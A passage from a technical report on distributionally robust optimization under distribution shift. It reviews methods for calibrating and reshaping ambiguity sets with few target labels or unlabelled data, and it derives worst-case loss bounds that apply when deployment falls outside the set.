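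Li, Li and Luedtke (2020), in *Discussion of Kallus (2020) and Mo, Qi, and Liu (2020)*, propose reducing this variability with estimators that use the source and calibration data together, and report much better precision in simulations. They find calibrating on the population of interest compelling, but question whether a larger set around the source is the right response to a large shift. In one of their examples, a feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often in the source, while 90% of the target population has the value 1. The smallest chi-squared set that contains this target also contains populations in which 90% have the value 0, or 90% have the value 2. Even a small calibration sample would rule those populations out, but any radius large enough to include the target includes them too.

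They think a set around the source is easier to justify when one rule will serve several populations, each with its own calibration sample. They would then choose the $c$ whose rule does best on the least favourable population. But with only a few labels from each population, noise can determine which one looks least favourable.

### Choosing by observed coverage

The result of coverage matching depends heavily on batch size, although the method looks more like a test of the certificate. Suppose the developer keeps the first model, scores each prediction as right or wrong, and requires the certificate to cover 90% of batches. On the calibration distribution, where the error rate is 18%, batches of ten require a certificate of 0.30, because three errors in ten are common. Batches of a hundred require only about 0.23. Batches of ten would also require 0.30 on the source distribution, where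 the error rate is 14%, so at that size the rule gives the same answer with or without the shift and mainly measures how much the average of ten predictions fluctuates.

Calibrating the radius from coverage requires many batches of labels. The synthetic experiments in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* use 50 batches of ten outcomes, all for the same feature value, and choose the smallest candidate radius that covers at least 90% of them. If a certificate covers 45 of 50 batches, the 95% interval for its true coverage rate runs from about 78% to 97%. That interval doesn't account for the search over radii, which favours candidates that did well on those batches by chance. Forty labels provide only four batches of ten, and even if the certificate covers all four, its true rate could be as low as 47%.

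### Radii that depend on the features

A single radius applies equally to every case, although a model may be more reliable for some cases than for others. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a neural network to predict a Wasserstein radius from current conditions and applies it to a portfolio of 20 American stocks, rebalanced daily. Another network forecasts a small set of possible returns, and the radius is set around that forecast. The method then chooses the portfolio weights that maximise the forecast return, minus penalties for risk and trading, and minus the radius times the Euclidean length of the weight vector. A larger radius therefore spreads the money more evenly across the stocks.

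The radius network learns from past forecast errors. If the error on some day is $e$ and the radius is $r$, the training loss is

$$\begin{cases} 0.9\,(e - r) & \text{if } e > r, \\ 0.1\,(r - e) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training penalizes a radius that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best radius is the 90th percentile of the error under the given conditions. Training also includes a small penalty on the size of the radius and ends with a stage that tunes the system for portfolio performance.

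Over 515 test days, the learned radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius chosen by validation. The learned radius gave a slightly lower annualised return (26.3% compared with 27.5%) and almost the same losses on the worst days. But it was at least as large as the forecast error on only 75.5% of days, below the 90% target.

Guo attributes this gap to a trade-off between coverage and performance, to which the size penalty contributes. The paper's comparisons give that explanation little support. Coverage was still 75.3% without the size penalty and 75.0% without the final tuning. Another possibility is that forecast errors were larger in the test period than in the calibration period. Even 90% coverage would have been a weaker property than coverage of a distribution, because it concerns the error on a single day. The method also used more than a thousand days of training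 data, far more than a few labels.

Diagnostic transport instead uses calibration data to correct a model's predicted distribution, and then sets a radius for the error that remains. It applies when the model predicts a full distribution for a single numerical outcome. Let $F(y \mid x)$ be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $y$. For each calibration case, the method computes $u_i = F(y_i \mid x_i)$, the percentile of the prediction at which the actual outcome fell. If the predictions are right, these percentiles are uniformly distributed among cases with the same features. Let $G_x(u)$ be the proportion of cases with features $x$ whose percentile is at most $u$. The correction moves each predicted outcome $y$ to

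$$T_x(y) = F^{-1}\!\left(G_x^{-1}\big(F(y \mid x)\big) \,\middle|\, x\right).$$

Suppose half of the outcomes for some type of case fall above the model's 80th percentile. Then $G_x(0.8) = 0.5$, so the map moves the predicted median up to the old 80th percentile. If the estimate of $G_x$ were perfect, the corrected prediction would match the true distribution. The method applies the same map to every distribution in a Wasserstein set around the original prediction, which shifts the set's centre and changes its shape.

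The paper's radius theorem covers outcomes within a known range of width $\Delta$. Suppose the estimate of $G_x$ is within $e_m(x)$ of the truth at every $u$, with probability at least $1 - \alpha/2$, and the developer represents the original prediction by $s$ simulated outcomes. The corrected set then contains the true distribution of outcomes for features $x$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if its radius is

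$$\Delta\left[e_m(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2s}}\right].$$

The second term is easy to shrink with more simulation, so the labels determine how small the radius can be. Under further conditions on the loss, the resulting certificate is valid and approaches the lowest achievable risk as both terms shrink.

With few labels, $e_m(x)$ is large. Even if all 40 calibration cases had exactly the features of interest, a standard bound would put it at about 0.23 at $\alpha = 0.05$. For power cuts of up to 48 hours, that means a radius of about 11 hours. In practice, only cases with similar features are informative, and there are few of these when the number of features is large. For one estimator, under a smoothness assumption, the paper derives an error that shrinks roughly like $m^{-1/(2+d)}$, where $m$ is the number of labels and $d$ is the number of features. Halving this error takes about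 eight times as many labels with one feature and about 4,000 times as many with ten.

The experiments used many more than a few labels. The synthetic ones had a single feature and used between 100 and 6,400 calibration cases, plus the 500 outcomes for coverage matching. The task was to buy supplies before demand was known, with each unit of shortage costing twenty times as much as a unit bought in advance. The method's regret, its extra cost compared with the best possible decision, generally fell as the calibration sample grew. When only the population's average had shifted, refitting the original model eventually did about as well. The largest gains came when 8% of outcomes formed a separate cluster of high demand that the fitted Gaussian model couldn't represent.

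The researchers also applied the method to power cuts in Indianapolis, using a model fitted to 2014–2016 data to make monthly decisions from January 2017 to August 2024. For most of that period, the method's regret was lower and steadier than that of ordinary Wasserstein DRO, with or without refitting.

Neither set of experiments used the radius from the theorem. The synthetic experiments used coverage matching, and the study of power cuts adjusted its radii based on how often the certificate had covered average losses over the previous 12 months. The results therefore support using the correction to improve decisions, but they don't test the coverage guarantee. As a practical substitute for $e_m(x)$, the paper proposes refitting the correction on resampled calibration data to see how much it varies, but notes that this doesn't guarantee coverage for every estimator.

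## Changing the centre and shape of the set

Diagnostic transport uses calibration labels to move an ambiguity set as well as size it. Other methods place the set's centre closer to the target population, or remove distributions that the target data make implausible. Either change can make a model less conservative without reducing the set's radius.

Suppose 80% of people in the source are in group A, 10% in B and 10% in C, and a model's losses on these groups are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. In the calibration distribution, B has grown to 20%, A has shrunk to 70% and C hasn't changed, so the model's loss is 0.26. If we measure distance by the share of people who would have to change group, the two distributions are 10 percentage points apart. The smallest set around the source that covers the calibration distribution also contains a population in which C has doubled, although there is no sign of that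 in the target data.

| Set | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| Within 10 points of the source | 0.30 |
| Within 2 points of the calibration distribution | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.27 |

The combined set has the lowest worst-case risk because the adversary can enlarge group C only by taking people from B, where the loss is already high. Taking them from A would put the population more than 10 points from the source.

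These reductions depend on knowing the calibration distribution well. Estimating one group's share to within two points takes about 1,500 labels. With 40 labels, the margin of error is about 12 points, and the combined set's worst-case risk goes back up to 0.30.

### Between the source and target moments

Taskesen, Yue and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential Domain Adaptation by Synthesizing Distributionally Robust Experts*, build sets from plentiful source data and a small labelled target sample. They study linear regression with squared loss, which makes the problem much smaller. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean vector and covariance matrix of the features and label together, and let $v = (\beta, -1)$ be the regression coefficients with $-1$ appended. The expected loss is

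$$v^\top(\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top)v,$$

so a distribution matters only through its means and covariances, known as its moments. The researchers measure the distance between two sets of moments by the order-2 Wasserstein distance between Gaussian distributions that have them. They also test a version based on KL divergence.

Their first strategy, "Interpolate, then Robustify", picks a point on the path between the source moments and the target moments and puts a ball around it. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the developer trusts the source. With the Wasserstein distance, the centre's mean is

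$$\mu_\lambda = \lambda\mu_S + (1-\lambda)\mu_T,$$

and its covariance $\Sigma_\lambda$ moves along the matching transport path. For a single variable, this means that the standard deviation also changes in a straight line. If $\rho$ is the square of the radius, the robust model solves

$$\min_\beta \; \sqrt{v^\top(\Sigma_\lambda + \mu_\lambda\mu_\lambda^\top)v} \; + \; \sqrt{\rho}\,\|v\|_2.$$

As with sets centred on the source, the radius is a regularisation weight, but the target labels now also change the data term.

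"Surround, then Intersect" puts one ball around the source moments and another around the target moments, and keeps only the distributions that lie in both. The balls have to be large enough to meet. If $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ are the squared radii and $W$ is the squared distance between the centres, the intersection is non-empty when

$$\rho_T \ge \left(\sqrt{W} - \sqrt{\rho_S}\right)^2$$

for any source radius up to the distance between the centres. In other words, the two radii must add up to at least that distance. If the centres are 5 units apart and the source ball has a radius of 3, the target ball needs a radius of at least 2. At exactly 2 the balls touch at a single set of moments, which lies on the path that the interpolation strategy uses. For the KL version there is no such simple formula, but a one-dimensional search finds a sufficient radius.

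Taskesen and colleagues train ten models, called experts, each with a different $\lambda$ or source radius, and combine their predictions using Bernstein online aggregation. When the true label of each new target case arrives, the method gives more weight to experts whose error was below the weighted average. The initial target labels determine where the sets are centred and roughly how large they are. In the interpolation strategy, for example, $\rho$ is a thirtieth of the squared distance between the source and target moments. Labels that arrive during deployment then determine how much to rely on each set.

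The experiments used five datasets, each starting with only as many target labels as features (between 9 and 38). The table shows the total squared error over the first 100 target cases, averaged over 100 runs and divided by the lowest error in its row. The last column shows the results for a single model retrained after every case on all the source and target data so far.

| Source and target | Interpolate, Wasserstein | Intersect, Wasserstein | Interpolate, KL | Intersect, KL | Reweighted source | Retrained |
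|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Lyft fares | 1.00 | 1.01 | 15.2 | 59.1 | 1.12 | 1.57 |
| Birth weights of boys and girls | 1.01 | 1.00 | 117.0 | 53.1 | 1.75 | 3.19 |
| Life expectancy in developing and developed countries | 1.00 | 1.01 | 19.0 | 8.25 | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Prices of older and newer houses | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Prices of coastal and inland houses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 72.8 | 1.90 | 1.14 | 3.39 |

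The two Wasserstein strategies performed almost equally well and beat everything else. The KL versions did badly, especially on birth weights. Taskesen and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability and to the asymmetry of KL divergence, which makes its settings harder to choose. The KL formulas invert the target covariance matrix, and a sample of $d$ examples with $d+1$ variables has no spread in at least two directions.

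It is less clear how much of the Wasserstein strategies' advantage comes from robustness. Another method averaged the coefficients of a source model and a target model, with no ambiguity set. Its error was between 4% and 41% above the best method's when most of the ten averages stayed close to the source model. That gap is modest, and it may not come from robustness alone, because the robust methods also interpolate moments instead of coefficients. The test cases came from the same distribution as the initial target labels, and nobody checked a certificate. The results show that a few labels can improve a set's position when the deployment distribution matches the calibration distribution.

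### Two estimates of the same outcome

Both balls can also come from source data. Wang, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift*, consider a decision about one new case whose features $x$ are known. They use no target labels and assume a pure covariate shift, meaning that outcomes depend on features exactly as in the source. The problem is difficult because the source may contain few cases like the new one.

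They estimate the distribution of outcomes for that case in two ways. A kernel estimate weights past outcomes by how similar their features are to $x$. It assumes no particular form for the relationship between features and outcomes, but it gets worse where source data are sparse. With one feature and one outcome, its error grows with the cube root of the ratio of how common such features are in deployment to how common they are in the source, so a ratio of eight doubles the error. The other estimate adds past residuals to a linear prediction. Its error doesn't depend on having similar past cases, but some error remains even with unlimited data if the true relationship isn't linear.

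The ambiguity set contains the distributions close to both estimates. As before, it is non-empty if and only if the two radii add up to at least the distance between the centres. If each radius is also large enough to cover its estimate's error, the set contains the true distribution of outcomes with high probability. Wang and colleagues then bound the extra loss from the chosen decision by a multiple of the smaller radius, so one poor estimate does little harm as long as its radius is large enough.

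The researchers tested the method on income data for about 196,000 Californians, reversing the proportions of people above and below age 25 between training and test. The intersection did better on average than either ball alone, and its results varied less. They also rebalanced portfolios monthly on four sets of American stock returns from 1963 to 2018. Among the eight main methods, the intersection had the highest Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) on three of the four sets. On the fourth, its ratio was 0.2673. The highest was 0.2681, from the researchers' alternative that needs less computation, a single ball around a weighted mix of the two estimates.

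In both tests, the researchers chose radii that added up to exactly the distance between the centres. Every distribution in such a set lies on a shortest path between the two estimates. The true distribution is very unlikely to be one of them, so the tests support the method as a way to combine two estimates but don't test its coverage guarantee.

Wang and colleagues suggest using the same construction with a large source sample and a small target sample as the centres. This works only with some distances. If the features are continuous, the two samples usually share no points, so no distribution has a finite KL or chi-squared divergence from both.

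### Anchoring a set with unlabelled target data

One way to avoid this problem is to smooth both samples first. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kepplinger and Vidyashankar, 2026) does this for a developer who has labelled source data and an unlabelled target sample, as the retailer did after its promotion.

A ball around the target needs a complete distribution at its centre, including labels. They borrow the labels from the source. If $P_S$ is the source distribution and $P_T$ the target distribution, the second centre is

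$$P_T^\circ(x, y) = P_T(x)\,P_S(y \mid x),$$

which has the target's features and the source's relation between features and labels. The ambiguity set contains every distribution $Q$ that satisfies

$$D_1(Q \,\|\, P_S) \le \rho_S \quad \text{and} \quad D_2(Q \,\|\, P_T^\circ) \le \rho_T,$$

where each divergence is either KL or the squared Hellinger distance, an f-divergence with $f(t) = (\sqrt{t}-1)^2$.

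When both divergences are KL, the conditions that define the adversary's best weights are easy to solve. As long as some constraint is active, the weight on a source example is proportional to

$$\varrho(x)^{\alpha}\, e^{\ell/\lambda}.$$

Here $\varrho(x)$ is how many times as common the features $x$ are in the target as in the source, $\lambda$ is the sum of the two constraints' multipliers, and $\alpha$ is the target constraint's share of that sum. At $\alpha = 0$ the weights are the ordinary KL weights, which ignore the target. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, they approach a combination of importance weighting, which makes the source features match the target's, and extra weight on high losses. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a customer type that is 16 times as common in the target as in the source gets 4 times the weight, before any adjustment for loss.

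Estimates of $\varrho$ can be very wrong when the target sample is small or noisy, so Kepplinger and Vidyashankar also pair a KL ball around the source with a Hellinger ball around the target, which dampens very large ratios without capping them. In a test on shifted images of clothing, this version stayed stable even when they severely corrupted the target features. Their finite-sample bounds apply to a simpler weighting that does not depend on the losses, and not to the DRO model itself.

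The certificate depends on $P_T$ lying in both balls, which the paper assumes. An unlabelled sample can't check this. $P_T$ and $P_T^\circ$ have the same features, so their KL divergence comes entirely from the labels:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_T \,\|\, P_T^\circ) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_T}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(y \mid x) \,\|\, P_S(y \mid x)\big)\big].$$

The target radius therefore has to be at least as large as the average conditional shift. Suppose 20% of source labels are positive whatever the features, and the target rate is 50%. The target radius then has to be at least 0.22, but the unlabelled sample would look the same if the rate were still 20%. The source radius has to cover both this conditional shift and the shift in the features, and unlabelled data can help to estimate only the shift in the features.

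The method also assumes that the source and target features overlap, meaning that any feature values in the target could also occur in the source. The retailer's new discounts violate this assumption, so the method wouldn't have worked for the retailer even with the right kind of data.

### How much weight to put on target labels

Kepplinger and Vidyashankar illustrate the value of a radius with a simpler problem that does have labels in both populations. They present it as an analogy to their method, not a special case of it. The task is to estimate the target's mean outcome from $n$ source labels and $m$ target labels. Both populations are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their means differ by at most $\Delta$. The estimate is a weighted average of the two sample means, with weight $a$ on the target's.

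The source mean is precise but may be off by as much as $\Delta$, while the target mean is unbiased but noisy. The largest possible mean squared error is therefore

$$(1-a)^2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \Delta^2\right) + a^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

The KL divergence between the populations is the squared difference in means divided by $2\sigma^2$. A radius of $\rho$ therefore allows $\Delta^2 = 2\sigma^2\rho$. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives the best weight,

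$$a^* = \frac{1/n + 2\rho}{1/n + 1/m + 2\rho}.$$

The weights below are for 10,000 source labels, 40 target labels and $\sigma = 1$. The target labels alone would give a root-mean-square error of 0.158.

| KL radius | Largest difference in means | Weight on the target | Worst-case root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.010 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 29% | 0.085 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 91% | 0.151 |

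The source data reduce the error a great deal when the populations are known to be close, but even 10,000 source labels are nearly useless if the means could differ by half a standard deviation.

The formula assumes the radius is known, and a wrong radius can cause a large error. If a developer assumes a radius of 0.005 when the means differ by 0.5, the error is about 0.36, more than twice the error from ignoring the source. The 40 labels give only weak protection against assuming too small a radius, because their mean has a standard error of 0.158, which is too large to reliably distinguish a difference of 0.1 from no difference.

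### Requiring the features to match

Unlabelled data can also serve as an exact constraint. The breast cancer experiment showed that a Wasserstein ball large enough to cover the true distribution can make a classifier useless. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* keeps the large ball but removes every distribution whose features don't match a large unlabelled sample or whose label proportions fall outside chosen intervals.

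This helps because most of a large radius is needed to reach the new feature values. In an ordinary ball, the adversary can use the radius in any way, including using all of it to make the labels harder to predict. With the constraint, it must first use part of the radius to move the labelled examples to where the unlabelled ones are, and it can use only the rest to make the labels harder to predict.

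The method gave a useful classifier and an informative certificate on all 14 datasets, at sample sizes where ordinary DRO with the same radius gave neither. This held whether the researchers supplied the exact label proportions or 95% intervals estimated from the labelled sample. Exact proportions could give strong certificates with fewer labels.

The constraint also changes how to choose a radius. Below some threshold the set is empty, which is easy to detect because the dual objective falls without limit. As the radius grew beyond the threshold, accuracy on new data stayed flat over a range of radii before the classifier's confidence dropped sharply. Frogner and colleagues therefore suggest taking the largest radius at which the classifier is still confident, for example with a median confidence of at least 0.7 on the unlabelled data. In their experiments, this radius was often large enough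 for coverage given a reasonable number of labelled examples.

In these experiments, the labelled and unlabelled data all came from the same distribution. If the feature distribution at deployment differs from that of the unlabelled sample, the set excludes the deployment distribution at every radius, because the constraint requires an exact match. By contrast, if an ordinary ball is too small, the developer can make it valid by enlarging it.

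### Sets built from parts of the source

The remaining constructions assume that the deployment distribution is made from recognisable parts of the source. In Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, the parts are several source populations, such as different hospitals. The method fits a model $\hat P_k(y \mid x)$ to each source and assumes that target labels follow some mixture of them,

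$$Q(y \mid x) = \sum_k \beta_k \hat P_k(y \mid x).$$

One radius limits how far the mixing weights $\beta_k$ may move from equal shares. A second limits how far the features may move from an unlabelled target sample, measured by a version of the Wasserstein distance that caps how far each example can move. The set's centre therefore has the target's features.

The researchers used the held-out selection described earlier to choose both radii from a grid of 30 combinations, with 10 target labels per class. They also reported results with radii chosen without target labels, which shows what those labels contributed. In the first three rows of the table, the source and target are different collections of digit images, with 10 unlabelled target images per class. In the last three, the target is a minority group that the source leaves out, such as a kind of bird on an unusual background.

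| Task | Source only | Radii chosen without target labels | Radii chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers to handwritten digits | 59.6% | 85.1% | 91.3% |
| Handwritten digits to postal digits | 63.4% | 90.5% | 91.2% |
| Postal digits to handwritten digits | 60.4% | 87.6% | 93.0% |
| Birds | 48.4% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| Faces | 35.5% | 76.0% | 85.0% |
| Coloured digits | 0.9% | 4.9% | 7.5% |

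Labels added between about 1 and 9 percentage points. On every task, most of the improvement over the source-only model came without them.

The last three rows call for some caution because the groups in these datasets combine a label with a background or other attribute, so every target example has the same label. A model that always predicted that label would score 100%. Target accuracy alone doesn't show how much accuracy the method lost on the other groups, and choosing radii using target labels would favour settings that bias the model toward that label.

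Coverage is also doubtful in these experiments. Each task had only one source dataset, so Kim and colleagues created ten artificial sources by drawing random subsamples, each a fifth the size of the original. They argue that some subsamples may resemble a single subpopulation. In the two-group example with 10,000 source examples, however, group B's share would range from only about 9% to 11% across ten such subsamples. If the group can't be inferred from the features, no mixture of the ten models describes a population in which B makes up 20% or 50%. Real hospitals would probably differ from one another more than these subsamples do.

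*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* starts from Group DRO, which allows any mixture of named groups, and adds a Wasserstein ball around each group, so it can handle changes within a minority group as well as changes in that group's share. The balls use the same cap on how far each example can move, measured in the model's learned features, so the adversary can't use up its budget by moving a few examples very far. The balls don't allow labels to change.

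The radius for group $g$ depends on how many training examples $n_g$ it has:

$$\epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

With 9,000 examples from group A and 1,000 from group B, group B's radius is three times as large as A's. The developer still has to choose $\epsilon$, and the paper suggests using the simulated shift described at the start of this report. The rule makes sense for sampling error, since small samples represent their groups less reliably, but less sense for a real change within a group. If a clinic's new instrument reads one unit too high for everyone, the shift is the same size in both groups, and collecting more source data doesn't reduce it.

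### What each set assumes

A developer choosing between these sets is mostly choosing which assumption to rely on.

| Construction | Target data used | What coverage requires |
|---|---|---|
| Taskesen and colleagues | A few labels | Deployment means and covariances lie within the chosen ball or balls |
| Wang and colleagues | The features of the case at hand | No conditional shift, and both estimates are within their radii of the truth |
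| Kepplinger and Vidyashankar | An unlabelled sample | Overlapping features, and a conditional shift no larger than the target radius allows |
| Frogner and colleagues | An unlabelled sample | Deployment features match that sample, and label proportions lie in the stated intervals |
| Kim and colleagues | An unlabelled sample, with labels optional | Deployment labels follow a mixture of the source models |
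| *Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* | None | The same groups, each changed by no more than its radius |

Assuming more about the shift makes the set smaller. In the two-group example, the certificate was much lower when the adversary could reweight only whole groups. However, that lower certificate may be false if anything changes within the groups.

Four of the six constructions use target data without needing any target labels, but without labels none of them can detect a conditional shift.

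### When one ball misses

An intersection of balls loses coverage if any one ball misses the deployment distribution, however large the others are.

In the two-group example, suppose a cautious developer allows group B's share to be within 40 points of its source share of 10%. This ball contains every share up to 50%, so it includes the deployment share. DRO chooses the second model and gives a certificate of 0.25, which is correct. The developer then collects accurate calibration labels, finds a share of 20%, and adds a second ball that allows shares within 10 points of that. The intersection contains only shares between 10% and 30%. DRO now chooses the first model and gives a certificate of 0.22, which is false because the model's loss in deployment is 0.30.

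To cover deployment, the calibration ball would need a radius of 30 points. The intersection would then contain every share up to 50%, as the source ball did, so the labels would not have made the set smaller.

The test for a non-empty intersection doesn't catch this failure, because it compares the radii with the distance between the two centres and doesn't use the deployment distribution. If the source ball had a radius of 5 points and the calibration ball 4, the set would be empty and the developer would know that something was wrong. In the example, the set is comfortably non-empty, but the deployment distribution lies 20 points outside it.

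More data sources make the problem worse. A developer with samples from five hospitals could put a ball around each and keep only the distributions in all five. Each extra ball can lower the certificate, but it can also exclude the deployment distribution. If each ball covers that distribution with 95% probability, the intersection is guaranteed to cover it with a probability of only 75%. Restoring 95% overall would require 99% for each ball, and therefore larger radii. This calculation allows only for sampling error. If none of the five hospitals resembles the one that later buys the model, larger samples don't help, because they only make the developer more confident in balls that exclude that hospital's distribution.

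## What still holds outside the set

When the deployment distribution lies outside the ambiguity set, the certificate can be false, as it was for the first model in the two-group example. A developer can often still bound the loss, but the bound depends on how far outside the set the distribution is. We assume for now that the developer knows this distance, and leave aside whether calibration data can predict it.

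### Paying for the excess distance

Fix a model and write $V(r)$ for its worst-case risk at radius $r$. Let $Q$ be the deployment distribution, at a Wasserstein distance $t$ from the set's centre $P$, with $t$ larger than $r$. Now mix the two, taking a fraction $r/t$ from $Q$ and the rest from $P$. Only that fraction of the probability has to move, so the mixture is within $r$ of $P$. It therefore belongs to the set, and the model's loss on it is at most $V(r)$. Turning the mixture into $Q$ takes at most another $t - r$ of work. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the loss, each unit of work raises the expected loss by at most $L$, so

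$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; V(r) + L\,(t - r).$$

In the two-group example, with the groups 10 units apart, the first model's loss rises by at most 0.04 per unit. A radius of 1 covers the calibration distribution and gives a certificate of 0.18. The deployment distribution is at distance 4, which is 3 units beyond the radius, so the bound is $0.18 + 0.04 \times 3 = 0.30$, equal to the deployment loss.

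The bound is rarely this tight. It is loose for the version of the first model whose loss climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 within one unit of group A and then stays there. That version has a Lipschitz constant of 0.4, and its worst-case risk at radius 1 is already 0.50, its maximum loss. The bound adds 1.2 to that risk, for a total of 1.70. Error rates have no bound of this kind, because a tiny move across the decision boundary changes the loss from 0 to 1.

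### The price of extra shift

In the steep version of the model, once the adversary has moved everyone to where the loss is highest, increasing the radius further does not raise the worst-case loss, a limit that the Lipschitz bound does not capture.

In general, each extra unit of radius raises the worst-case risk by no more than the previous unit did. This is because an equal mixture of the worst distributions for two radii is no further from the centre than the average of the radii, and its risk is the average of the two worst-case risks. The worst-case risk at the average radius is therefore at least that high, so $V$ is concave. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove this for very general transport costs and derive the Wasserstein dual from it. For the order-2 distance, $V$ is concave in the square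 of the radius. The mixture argument also works for KL and chi-squared sets.

A concave curve lies below each of its tangents, and the dual supplies the tangent. For both families of sets, the dual has the form

$$V(r) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \{\lambda r + g(\lambda)\},$$

where $g$ doesn't depend on the radius. Let $\lambda^*$ be the best multiplier at radius $r$. It may not be the best one at a larger radius $t$, but the minimum there can't exceed the value at $\lambda^*$. Hence

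$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; V(t) \;\le\; V(r) + \lambda^*(t - r).$$

The multiplier is the amount the bound rises per unit of extra shift. For the steep model at radius 1, the multiplier is zero, so the bound is 0.50 instead of 1.70.

With the order-1 Wasserstein distance, the dual multiplier on the radius never exceeds the loss's Lipschitz constant $L$, because a penalty of $L$ per unit distance already offsets any gain from moving probability mass. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) gives a short proof for finite spaces, and *A stochastic smoothing framework for nonconvex-nonconcave minEmax problems* (2025) proves the same bound for continuous data. Ganguly and Křetínský also computed worst cases on a line of five states with losses of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 100. The average loss plus $Lr$ matched the worst-case risk up to a radius of 0.1 and overestimated it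 at larger radii.

The tangent does not help with linear models for which DRO is ordinary regularisation, because $L$ is an optimal multiplier at every radius, by a result from Kuhn and colleagues. For logistic regression with fixed labels, each unit of extra shift therefore always raises the worst-case loss by $\|w\|_*$, the norm in the penalty.

### Extending a chi-squared certificate

For the first model, the worst-case risk over a chi-squared set is $0.14 + 0.12\sqrt{r}$, so the price at radius $r$ is $0.06/\sqrt{r}$. With 40 calibration labels and a margin for sampling error, the radius was 0.73 and the certificate about 0.24. The deployment distribution is at a radius of 1.78 and costs 0.30, so the certificate fails. But the price at 0.73 is about 0.07, and extending the certificate along that slope gives

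$$0.243 + 0.070 \times (1.78 - 0.73) \approx 0.32,$$

which holds.

| Radius | Certificate | Price per unit of radius | Certificate extended to 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 1.78 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.30 |

The smallest radius that covers the calibration distribution gives a poor extension. Its bound of 0.48 is valid but only slightly below 0.50, the loss if everyone belonged to group B. As the radius approaches zero, the slope of the bound with respect to the radius grows without limit, so a chi-squared set of radius zero has no extension. The margin for sampling error therefore also improves the extension, because it increases the radius to where the bound rises more slowly.

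Someone who knows the distance and still has the source data can get a tighter bound than the tangent gives by recomputing the worst-case risk at 1.78, which gives 0.30. The tangent is more useful to a buyer who has neither the data nor the means to solve the dual, because its value and slope at one point are enough to turn any assumed distance into a bound.

### A group the source never contained

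A penalty per unit of distance between source and target gives no useful bound when that distance is infinite, as it is under KL or chi-squared divergence if group C is present in the target but absent from the source.

The developer can still split the population. Suppose group C makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment, the rest of the population has a distribution inside the set, and no loss exceeds $M$. Then

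$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)\,V(r) + \varepsilon M.$$

If losses can't exceed 1 and group C makes up 20% of deployment, the first model's certificate at radius 0.73 becomes $0.8 \times 0.243 + 0.2 \approx 0.39$. No better bound is possible without information about group C. The certificate and the price depend only on source losses, so they would be the same whether the model's loss on group C was 0 or $M$.

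Ganguly and Křetínský showed this numerically with a disaster that had zero probability under the source. When they raised its loss from 50 to 1,000, the worst-case risk over a KL set didn't change, while the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein set rose by 807.5, or 85% of the increase in loss. At a loss of 1,000, the worst-case distribution in the Wasserstein set must therefore have given the disaster a probability of at least 85%, so a set that includes the missing outcome can still be far too conservative about it.

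A Lipschitz constant can improve on $M$. If group C is 10 units from group A, counting any difference in labels, and the first model's loss never rises by more than 0.04 per unit, its loss on group C is at most 0.5. The developer can check that slope without data from group C, because they can calculate the model's loss for any features and label. However, finding the steepest slope of a neural network is hard.

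### Choosing a model by its price

At a radius of 0.73, the two models in the example have nearly the same worst-case risk, 0.243 and 0.236, but their Lagrange multipliers on the radius constraint are very different, about 0.070 for the first model and 0.018 for the second. This difference matters to a developer who expects deployment to go beyond the radius, but DRO compares only the worst-case risks.

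Robust satisficing makes the price the objective. Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, trace the idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that decision makers often look for a satisfactory option instead of the best one. The developer chooses an acceptable loss $\tau$, which has to be at least as high as ERM's average training loss, and solves

$$\min_{\theta,\; k \ge 0} \; k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, z)] \le \tau + k\,D(Q, \hat P_n) \quad \text{for every } Q.$$

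The smallest possible $k$ is the model's fragility, the rate at which its loss can rise above the target as the population moves away from the training data. This definition does not use a radius.

For a chi-squared set, a model with mean loss $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ needs $\mu + \sqrt{t}\,\sigma \le \tau + kt$ at every distance $t$. The smallest $k$ that achieves this is

$$k = \frac{\sigma^2}{4(\tau - \mu)},$$

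as long as the formula for the worst-case risk is exact where the line touches the curve. At a target of 0.18, the first model's fragility is 0.09. The second model isn't eligible, because its loss is 0.21 even without a shift. At a target of 0.22, the fragilities are 0.045 and 0.0225, so satisficing chooses the second model. It guarantees a loss of at most 0.26 in deployment, where the actual loss is 0.25. The switch comes at a target of about 0.215.

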